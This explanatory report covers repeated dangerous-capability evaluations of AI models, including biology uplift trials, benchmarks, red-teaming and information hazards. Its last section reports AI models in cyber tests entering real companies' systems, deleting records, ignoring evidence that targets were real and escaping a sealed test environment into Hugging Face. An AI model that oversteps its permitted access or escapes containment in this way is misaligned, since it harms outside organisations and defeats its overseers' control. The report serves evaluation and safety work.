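# Repeating dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models: verification, duplication and information hazards

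## What is a dangerous-capability trial, and what counts as repeating one?

A dangerous-capability trial tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. The harms are mostly biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems and large-scale manipulation of people. Developers run such trials on their own models before releasing them, and government institutes, non-profits and university groups run others. In an early paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued that developers train general-purpose models without knowing everything the models will be able to do, so someone has to look for dangerous abilities deliberately.

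Much of this testing overlaps, as in two small laboratory experiments. In 2024 Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, asked eight people to carry out basic biology procedures. Some could use Claude, and the others had only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no sign that Claude helped, though everyone did surprisingly well. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, then ran a similar experiment with ChatGPT o1, made by Anthropic's rival OpenAI. They recruited ten people with no laboratory experience, all employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Five had the chatbot and the internet, and five had only the internet. Both groups had to insert a small ring of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria so that the bacteria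 would produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin.

Both experiments address the worry that a chatbot could guide an untrained person through making something like a dangerous virus. Evaluators cannot give beginners a dangerous virus, so they use a proxy task, a harmless task that needs the same skills, such as getting bacteria to make proinsulin. Romero-Severson and colleagues rank safety first among their criteria for a good proxy. They require both that the ingredients be harmless and that no likely mistake produce anything hazardous. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, warn that performance on a proxy does not always predict performance on the real task. Checking this directly would require running the dangerous task itself.

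In the broad sense, a repeat is any further trial of a question already tested, whoever runs it and whichever model they test. Los Alamos repeated Anthropic's trial in this sense. But the model, the task, the people and the laboratory were all different, so if the two results had conflicted, nobody could have said why.

### Four kinds of trial

The cheapest trial to run is a question set, or benchmark, which is a fixed list of questions that an evaluator puts to the model and scores. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in Massachusetts, wrote a widely used one called the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment and how to fix it. Three dozen leading experts who took portions of the test averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%.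 Only the people who write and grade the questions need to see anything sensitive. The drawback is that a score measures the model without the person using it. Question sets also become less useful as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most published biology sets, though not on the virology test.

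In red-teaming, an expert tries to draw harmful answers out of a chatbot. When David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, tested one such product, it described how to make a known pathogen resist treatment. He said it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which cites the New York Times. An expert's time costs more than rerunning a question set, and when red-teaming succeeds, it leaves the expert with hazardous text. It remains unclear how much that text would help an attacker. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that red-teaming exercises usually stop once the harmful answer appears, and rarely compare it with what a determined person could have found through a search engine.

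In cyber security, evaluators often test the model as an agent, meaning that it runs commands and uses software tools by itself over many steps. They build a simulated network of computers, set the agent a goal inside it, such as reaching a protected file, and record how far it gets. Shevlane and colleagues list the relevant skills as finding weaknesses in systems, writing code to exploit them, making good decisions once inside and evading detection. Such a test needs engineers and computing power but no human participants. Because the model takes actions, the safety of people outside the test depends on the simulated network having no way out.

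The fourth kind is the human uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model, usually by random assignment. "Uplift" is the difference the model makes. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty people with at least one university biology course worked through tasks covering the steps of creating a biological threat. Within each group, people were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Other uplift trials use existing question sets. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI models on questions from the virology test and similar sets. Scale AI's *LLM Novice Uplift* reports that the longest tasks took up to 13 hours.

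A wet-lab trial is an uplift trial in which participants do physical laboratory work instead of answering questions. Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI and biology, ran the largest so far in this literature. Its *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes 153 participants, most of them undergraduates in science and engineering, who worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks. According to the trial's technical paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the researchers registered in advance that success meant completing all three of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The chatbots made no significant difference on that measure.

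Vaccaro and colleagues propose a standard way to express such results, the ratio

U = HAI / H

where HAI is the performance of people working with the model and H that of people working without it. If the first group averages 50 points on a task and the second 20, U is 2.5; a U of 1 means the model added nothing. Where nobody succeeds unaided, H is zero and the ratio has no finite value, and the paper treats that case as an alarm in its own right. The ratio is easy to grasp but it hides the baseline. Going from one success in a hundred to two gives the same U as going from forty to eighty. The paper also recommends a third condition in which the model does the task alone, since otherwise a high score may only show that people copied out its answers.

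Cost gives only a rough ranking of the four kinds. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by an organiser of the Active Site trial, gives that trial's cost as $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology question set and $2.9 million for another biology set, LAB-Bench. (METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and an RCT is a randomised controlled trial.) So a question set can cost more to build than a wet-lab trial costs to run. The clearer difference in cost comes with the second use, when the question set has already been built but the trial has to be run again.

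Uplift trials are also scarcer. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven large developers, with having run one; it evidently did not count OpenAI's older GPT-4 study. The trials also vary widely in size. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies in biology and other fields. The studies' samples ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

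### From a result to a decision

Developers usually run these trials to decide whether a model needs stronger protection before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the written policies of twelve companies, nine of which set capability thresholds, which describe abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for example, covers a model that can give a person with basic technical training meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. The equivalent threshold in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. Some laws now require evaluations too.

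A trial rarely shows clearly that a model has crossed such a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on a stricter set of protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. It did so because the model's results had improved until Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model could help someone build a weapon, though it did not claim to have proved this. In this kind of decision, the more serious error is a trial that makes the model look weaker than it is.

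Evaluators put a lot of effort into elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, further training or practised users. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the participants never uploaded a photograph to the chatbot, although a picture of a failed experiment may be what it needs to diagnose the fault. At Los Alamos, volunteers in early sessions used a version of ChatGPT that took video and audio, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing red buttons on machines that had none. The problem seemed to go away with o1. A second team that elicits more ability from the same model may report a different result even if neither team made an arithmetic error.

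Safeguards are the refusals, filters and access limits that stop a released model from giving dangerous help. A trial that leaves them on measures the protection along with the underlying ability, so many trials switch them off. Measuring the full danger requires a version of the model that will help with almost anything. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a "railfree" or "helpful-only" version as one that has no filters around it and lacks the habit of refusing that ordinary models learn in training. SecureBio tested such a version of OpenAI's model alongside the one OpenAI meant to launch.

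### Five kinds of repeat

Repeating a trial can mean at least five different things. People who complain that evaluators keep doing the same trial may well mean a different kind of repetition from people who complain that nobody ever checks one.

- The same test on a newer model: a virology test that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4.5 turns up again in the report that Anthropic published with a later Claude.
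- The same test on a rival's model: Anthropic reports Claude's score on the Virology Capabilities Test, and SecureBio has put the test to GPT-5.6 Sol.
- An outsider's test of the same model: SecureBio examined GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it.
- A new trial with new participants: Active Site recruited 153 novices to study a question that Anthropic had put to eight people.
- A reanalysis of existing data: Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back through the transcripts of the Active Site trial and found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice.

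One piece of work can be two of these at once, as SecureBio's was.

Repeating a question set on a newer model is routine. The questions already exist, so a new score takes some computing and grading. Anthropic could show Claude passing the expert average on the virology test within a year because each new score needed only another run.

An uplift trial can't be repeated with the same participants, because someone who has spent eight weeks learning to grow cells is no longer a novice. Testing the next model therefore requires new people, more laboratory time and another ethics approval. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and developers launched four leading models while it was under way. Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* had called early on for comparing chatbots with search engines again for each new generation of models. The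 *Five lessons* post proposes a more modest schedule, with an in-depth trial of several models about every six months and question sets for the releases in between.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest getting more use out of each human trial by fitting a regression that predicts uplift, U, from a model's scores on question sets. The regression is U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ, where each BM is the score on one question set and each β is how much uplift has changed with that score. A developer could then estimate U for a small update from question sets alone, and recruit people only for spot checks or when the estimate was high. The idea is sensible, but there is very little data for it. The coefficients have to come from past human trials, and the paper's table of public evaluations has nine rows, several without a sample size. The Active Site result also suggests that high scores on questions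 can be only loosely related to success in the lab.

### Verification, duplication and the cost of checking

Independent verification is a repeat by people who do not depend on the first result and do not share the first trial's likely errors. Needless duplication is a repeat whose result could not change any conclusion or decision that matters. Neither definition depends on how closely the second trial resembles the first. OpenAI made a judgement of this kind in *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, its report on a biology model built by training GPT-5.5 further. It gave no new results for abilities outside biology because it considered them comparable to the parent model's. If so, little was lost by not testing them again, but readers have to take OpenAI's word that they are comparable.

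In most sciences, researchers address that sort of dependence by publishing enough for a stranger to repeat the work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) makes transparency, repeatability and verification a principle of good trial design. In dangerous-capability trials, this principle conflicts with the need to limit information hazards, the risks that arise when true information spreads to someone who could use it to cause harm. Paskov and colleagues found that published uplift studies often omit key details of their methods for safety reasons, and that three of the sixteen studies they discussed were unlikely to be published at all because of security or commercial concerns.

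In Anthropic's other uplift trials, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders scored the plans against a detailed rubric. To repeat the trial, an outside team would need the model without safeguards, a rubric that separates good weapons plans from bad ones, and about twenty new people willing to write such plans. Outside checks give the public more than the developer's word for what its model can do, but they also mean that more people see hazardous material and do hazardous work.

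## What have the repeated biology trials found?

In the trials published so far, AI models helped people a good deal with written plans and questions about biology, but helped beginners much less, if at all, with physical laboratory work. Most of these trials were small, and nearly all used models that developers have since replaced.

### Plans on paper

In the earliest trials, participants planned biological attacks. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes one such trial, run for the American research institute RAND. In it, 36 experts, students and novices drafted plans using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two unnamed chatbots. Compared with the internet-only plans, those made with one chatbot scored slightly lower and those made with the other slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant,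 meaning that chance could easily account for it. The chatbots still had their safeguards and refused some requests, so the study provides little evidence of what the same models could have done without them.

OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, also from 2024, had a hundred participants and used a research version of the model that refused less often. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of plans by 0.88 points for biologists with doctorates and 0.25 points for students. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 points for the students. OpenAI did not find the effect statistically significant. Both studies are dated, since GPT-4 is several generations old, but nearly every later trial has kept their basic comparison.

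Anthropic repeated the planning exercise with fewer people and newer models, testing beginners with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then Claude Opus 4. In March 2025 it reported that even the best plan contained mistakes that would make it fail in practice. The gain with Opus 4 was large enough to count towards the AI Safety Level 3 decision, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

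Anthropic also ran trials with people who already knew biology. In a trial for its 2025 system card on Claude Opus 4.5 (the report a developer publishes with a model), biologists with doctorates worked on a written task about reconstructing a virus. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. For its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a 33-person trial in which biologists wrote protocols for what it calls catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with AI earned 0.64 of the available marks on average and those without it 0.37, an uplift ratio U of about 1.7. This difference was statistically significant, unlike those in the 2024 studies, but graders judged none of the plans fully viable. Anthropic published the scores but not the plans.

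Not every paper-based trial has favoured the chatbots. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, asked trained biologists to predict the consequences of releasing mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Those with a chatbot did slightly worse than those without one, though this difference was not significant either. Some of the chatbot users had believed facts that it invented.

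A planning trial rewards fluent, detailed writing, which is what chatbots do best. Someone can raise a plan's score by copying in steps they could never carry out. So Anthropic's results are decent evidence that AI improves plans, for experts as well as beginners, but a score 1.7 times as high does not mean that a plan is 1.7 times as likely to work.

### First attempts in the laboratory

Testing whether people can carry out a chatbot's instructions requires laboratory trials. Anthropic's experiment with eight people found no benefit from Claude. At Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues found no significant difference between the five people with ChatGPT o1 and the five without it, though the results slightly favoured the chatbot group. Wrong answers from the chatbot sometimes delayed participants.

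Both experiments were too small to detect any but very large effects. With five people in each group, a difference in success rates is significant on a standard test only if the groups differ by at least four people, for example if everyone with the chatbot succeeds and only one person without it does. Even a doubling of a beginner's chance of success would usually go undetected.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported its own laboratory work in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* groups this study with those of Anthropic and Los Alamos as hands-on trials that were short, had ten or fewer participants, or both. The Institute's report also covers what models can do by themselves, such as designing workable plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes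 into cells.

### Eight weeks with 153 novices

Active Site ran a far larger and longer trial. From late June to late August 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques. After everyone took a four-hour course in using chatbots, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use chatbots and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

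The chatbots were the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers off. Active Site added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August, with much of the trial already over. It blocked AI tools for the internet group on both the laptops and the network. Four people in that group later reported occasionally using AI for study, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

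The tasks modelled reverse genetics (building a virus from its genetic sequence) using harmless materials. Participants received a goal but no instructions. For cell culture, the goal was to keep human cells growing through three transfers to fresh containers, with most of them still alive. Participants chose their supplies from a list that included things they did not need, and they could try as often as they liked.

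Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site cautions that one or two people can swing this comparison, and two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher completion rate.

Few people had expected such low success rates. When Active Site chose its sample size, it assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, said the result surprised many experts and described it as a snapshot of mid-2025. With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect on this measure.

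The clearest sign in the trial that the chatbots helped came from cell culture, one of the separate tasks. In that task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of the usual standard for significance (P = 0.059, where the cut-off is 0.05). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. These results need some caution because the researchers tested only for a benefit, not for harm, and did not correct for testing several tasks. Leaving out the people who dropped out can also make two randomly assigned groups less alike.

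After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the combined results of all five tasks. They estimated that, on a typical task of this kind, people with AI succeed 1.42 times as often as people without it. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true ratio has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%.

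Because of those assumptions, the model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, even though the AI group did slightly worse on it. The model assumes that AI has similar effects on different tasks, so the plentiful results from one task inform the estimate for a task in which almost nobody succeeded. This is a reasonable way to use scarce data, but anyone who thinks that chatbots help with growing cells and not with assembling DNA should put less weight on the pooled figure.

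The AI group also made more partial progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The count was higher in the AI group for 21 of the steps, and the exception was final success in molecular cloning. If this pattern is real, the chatbots helped people to get started and keep going more than they helped them to finish. Some of them might have finished with another month in the laboratory.

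The participants with chatbots were not very impressed by them. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, those with chatbots came to think less of their help, while those without became more confident that a chatbot would have helped. Participants who used the chatbots more were not more successful at cell culture. This makes it less likely that participants simply used the chatbots too little to benefit, though they may have used them badly.

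A participant who completed the core sequence was still far from being able to make a virus unaided. The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified parts of the cloning, and let participants do the tasks as separate exercises. However, a determined person might have better tools and more practice with chatbots than these novices. The researchers say the result may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. They published their plans and analysis code, but the paper does not list the participants' chatbot conversations among its public files.

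### The same month, a fourfold gain

Within days of Active Site's paper, SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published an apparently opposite result. According to *LLM Novice Uplift*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The trial used eight sets of biology tasks, all done on computers.

The study had two cohorts. Ten people from backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months. They alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it, so that the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did the longer computer tasks, usually one each, either with AI or without. The available models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through,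 Claude Opus 4. Participants could have several models open at once and check one's answer against another's.

The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Novices without AI had an adjusted accuracy of about 5%, or odds of roughly 0.053 (5 to 95). Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.22, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%, in line with the "over 17%" that the researchers report. Novices with AI were therefore right about three and a half times as often, not 4.16 times. The 95% confidence interval, from 2.63 to 6.87, also applies to the odds ratio.

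Average scores on four of the tasks show how much it varied:

| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A DNA-fragment programming task | 16.7% | 77.8% | no figure |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | no figure |

Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four question sets for which experts' scores existed. The exception was SecureBio's molecular biology test, where the experts scored 32.5% and the novices with AI 25.3%. The models alone scored 49.2% on that test, so the novices often failed to get, or did not trust, correct answers that the models could give. Most novices tried to check the models' answers, but they were frequently worse than the models at identifying correct ones, and those who deferred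 to the models more tended to score higher.

Long-Form Virology was the only task set that showed no gain. The researchers suspect they made it too easy for the people without AI by giving everyone the scientific paper that contained the method. They also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions to participants, and some models refused to help. The result may therefore come from the test rather than from any limit of the chatbots.

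The models kept their safeguards, unlike those in Active Site's trial. The researchers report that 89.6% of the participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past the safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards barely hindered anyone. This measure is rather weak, because the 89.6% would include anyone who met a refusal but did not mention it. Still, it suggests that refusals were not a major obstacle for this group, which included people with experience testing AI models.

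Other weaknesses affect how far the result generalises. Participants knew whether they were supposed to have AI, which may have changed how hard they tried. A few also found questions from two public sets online, so the researchers stopped using one set early and asked people not to look at the answers to the other. More importantly, ten people did all the short-answer work. Comparing participants with themselves removes differences in ability between the groups, but ten people are still a small sample of beginners. The researchers published overall results without operational detail, and some of their question sets are private.

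### Why the two results do not conflict

The gap between the Active Site and Scale AI trials' intervals does not show that their results conflict. The interval for Active Site's pooled estimate ends at 2.62, and the Scale AI trial's starts at 2.63, but the first figure compares success rates and the second compares odds. They also concern different activities.

Participants in the Scale AI trial had to produce answers, and each correct one counted. Active Site's participants had to produce living cells and working DNA, and the main measure gave them credit only if they succeeded at three demanding tasks. A chatbot can supply a full answer, but it can't do the lab work. Beginners seem to learn physical techniques better by watching someone do them, which would explain why YouTube was popular with them.

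Part of the gap between the headline figures also comes from how well people did without AI. Novices with only the internet scored 5.1% on the virology test, so AI could have improved their results almost twentyfold. In Active Site's cell culture task, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, so even if everyone with AI had succeeded, their success rate would have been only 1.8 times as high.

Novices also had to use chatbots differently in the two trials. In the Scale AI trial, an expert had already written the question with the relevant details and proper terms, so a participant could pass it to a model more or less unchanged. When cells died in Active Site's laboratory, the participant had to notice, decide which facts mattered and describe the problem. Active Site's researchers offer this as one reason why scores on question sets may overstate how much a model helps beginners. It is also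 consistent with the fact that many people in their AI group never uploaded a picture.

A high score on a question set shows that a model has the knowledge, but not whether a beginner can extract it and act on it. In 2025 the best model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the virology test, and SecureBio has tested a pre-release model that outscored all of them. Once a model beats every expert, a further rise in its score is very little evidence of what a novice could do with it. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed many such sets for RAND in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* and found that a large share of the questions no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains came mainly on a smaller group of difficult questions, which in theory matter more for real risks.

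Some developers are trying to make the questions more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which an AI agent interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI objects that existing test sets use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which may lack the ambiguity of everyday results. The new tasks should be a better test of whether a model can recognise a failed experiment. However, they involve no human participants, so they cannot show whether a beginner would have given the model the right data.

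### New findings from old transcripts

The usual explanation for Active Site's result is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. If that were the full explanation, better chatbots might never help novices much. Other people replied that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. The published success rates couldn't settle the question because they don't distinguish failures caused by poor manual skill from failures caused by bad advice.

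Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the records to separate the two. They focused on molecular cloning, the one task on which the AI group had done worse. Before starting laboratory work, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and choose a suitable method for joining them. This part only requires reading sequences, so a good model should be able to do it if the user provides enough information.

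In the original analysis, the AI group appeared to have managed this step easily. Of the 60 people who asked for materials, 56 asked for the correct ones, but only 12 went on to make the correct plasmids. By that count, the other 44 had the right materials and still failed, which strongly suggested a lack of hands-on skill.

But many of the 56 had asked for extra pieces along with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' laboratory notebooks to see which pieces each person had used in the final attempt. They found that 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination, and four more had used the right pieces with the wrong method. The other 29 made attempts that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Counting only these 29 people raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% to as much as 41%.

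The chatbots' wrong advice helps to explain these errors. Active Site's paper had already noted that the models produced incorrect sequences and recommended unsuitable supplies. The recount shows that such mistakes may have caused much of the failure before manual skill mattered.

This result undermines the inference from "novices with chatbots failed" to "chatbots cannot teach laboratory work". It does not show that the hands-on part was easy, because more than half of the people with a workable plan still failed. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful, in which case fewer than 41% of the others would have succeeded even with the right pieces. The count covers only the AI group, so it doesn't show whether people with just the internet made the same mistakes less often.

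Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with poorly written prompts, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift. This seems plausible, particularly for cloning, where the error was in the advice. But it is a prediction about people based on how models behave, and a participant who receives correct advice still has to recognise it, follow it and do the work.

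They could learn all this without recruiting new participants only because Active Site had stored the conversations and notebooks in enough detail for other people to study. Success rates alone would not have advanced the argument about tacit knowledge.

### What each trial added

The two 2024 studies established a way of measuring uplift, and OpenAI's also compared experts with students. Anthropic's planning trials with beginners had much the same design, but they produced new information because the model was newer. Tests of this kind had shown little uplift with older chatbots and now showed some, and Anthropic acted on the result. Its trials with biologists added more, because they tested people who need less help to become dangerous. A company that tested only beginners could miss the point at which AI starts to help trained people.

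The Los Alamos trial came closest to merely resembling its predecessor. It had too few participants to add much evidence on whether chatbots help beginners, but the organisers learned how novices use a chatbot at the bench, which is useful to know before designing a larger trial.

The Active Site trial was the first large enough to put a rough upper limit on how much chatbots help novices. If its statistical model is right, mid-2025 chatbots probably did not make a novice more than about 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The Scale AI trial reused several existing question sets but added a new comparison by scoring beginners, experts and models on some of the same questions, which showed how much of a model's ability its users fail to use.

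There seems to be no published wet-lab trial with 2026 models yet, and none at any date with people who already have laboratory experience. Existing trials therefore leave open whether better advice about cloning leads to more successful cloning. They also leave open whether people with training benefit from AI sooner than novices, as they may, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the British government has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which could host such trials, with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the lab's two aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon.

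## Who can be harmed by running a trial?

Answering the questions that the biology trials left open would take more trials, and every trial puts someone at some risk. Participants may get hurt or see distressing things. Staff and expert testers handle the most sensitive material. A test may affect outsiders' computers or communities, and the public could be harmed if a participant later misused a skill. Harm to outsiders has been documented. In 2026, models from four developers entered real organisations' systems during tests. Concerns about participants and the public are based mainly on what the work involves.

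### Participants

In a wet-lab trial, beginners handle chemicals, equipment and living cells. The trial tests what people can do with a chatbot as their only teacher, so staff would spoil the result if they corrected poor technique. Wrong advice from the chatbot about a chemical could injure someone. The main protection is to use a harmless proxy task, which should limit the dangers to roughly those of a student laboratory class.

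A planning trial carries little physical danger, but some people may find it upsetting to work out how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants also leave searches, chatbot conversations and drafts that would look like preparation for a crime to anyone who didn't know about the trial. A participant who had promised confidentiality might find these records hard to explain.

All of these risks are inferred from the tasks, not from recorded injuries. Even if the published studies reported no injuries, that wouldn't show that none occurred, because the studies leave out so much.

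### Staff and expert testers

A grader in a planning trial may read dozens of plans, while each participant writes only one. Evaluators can also call on the same few specialists for every new model, so repeating trials affects graders more than participants, who usually take part once. The possible harms to graders are similar to those for participants, but an expert who has read many dangerous answers may also attract people who want that knowledge, though this too is a fear rather than a reported case.

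Organisations that run tests have been attacked, though not necessarily because they run tests. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up substantial credit for running public AI models. In May, attackers systematically probed its servers and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. A test can also damage the tester's own computers, as OpenAI discovered in July.

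### The public, if a participant misuses a skill

The added danger from laboratory work seems small, because Active Site's participants practised techniques that universities teach routinely. Anthropic's planning trials are more worrying because participants practised planning an attack, some of them with an unrestricted Claude, although the early plans would not have worked.

Organisers can reduce the risk by recruiting people they already know something about, as Los Alamos did with its own employees. But such people are less like the untrained strangers whose abilities the trial is supposed to measure.

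A clean record would have to cover many participants to provide much reassurance. Suppose none of Active Site's 153 participants ever misuses the training. At the usual 95% confidence level, that would still be compatible with a true misuse rate of almost 2%, which would be alarming for an outcome this serious.

A smaller accident could also do lasting damage to public confidence. Speaking about AI and biology in general, Stanford microbiologist David Relman warned in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that "all it will take is one screw-up" to destroy trust in science for years.

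### Outsiders reached by cyber tests

Most of the documented cases began with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a hidden piece of information (the flag) on a simulated network.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's July review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but some of the test machines were connected. In three incidents, spanning six runs, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

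In the most serious incident, a model obtained credentials and entered a company database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, harmful code from the test ran on 15 outside computers, including one that belonged to a security company, and the model then entered more of that company's systems. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by then had not noticed anything.

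Anthropic's first search missed some records. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review, it found a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. In its fuller account, it also reported that one model had deleted records belonging to a real company.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. But its later analysis found that the models had disregarded evidence that the systems were real and had pursued the flag recklessly. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Simulated results may not carry over to real systems, but these suggest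 that closing the open connection addresses only part of the problem.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has since added monitors that can block an action during a run, and outside partners must now meet its requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

OpenAI's July incident was different because the models got past the controls of a test environment that was supposed to be sealed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models compromised parts of OpenAI's own research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the intrusion at Hugging Face to July 11–13 and OpenAI's discovery of suspicious activity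 to July 19. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Hugging Face recovered a record of roughly 17,600 actions by the agents and that the campaign touched four accounts on other outside services.

OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on the company's technical report, describes several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. The plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes stronger network barriers, regular automated security tests, monitoring of the models' written reasoning and a central process for handling incidents. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' behaviour separately.

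Gold (2026) reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that a Muse Spark model also broke into an unnamed company and changed its internal system. Meta promised a full account after its investigation. Google confirmed that Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

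Google told the affected companies and the US authorities, but according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, it confirmed the breaches publicly only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google said Gemini had done no damage and compared the breaches to a bug bounty exercise, in which researchers look for security weaknesses. The comparison is weak because companies that offer bug bounties invite people to look, and these three had not.

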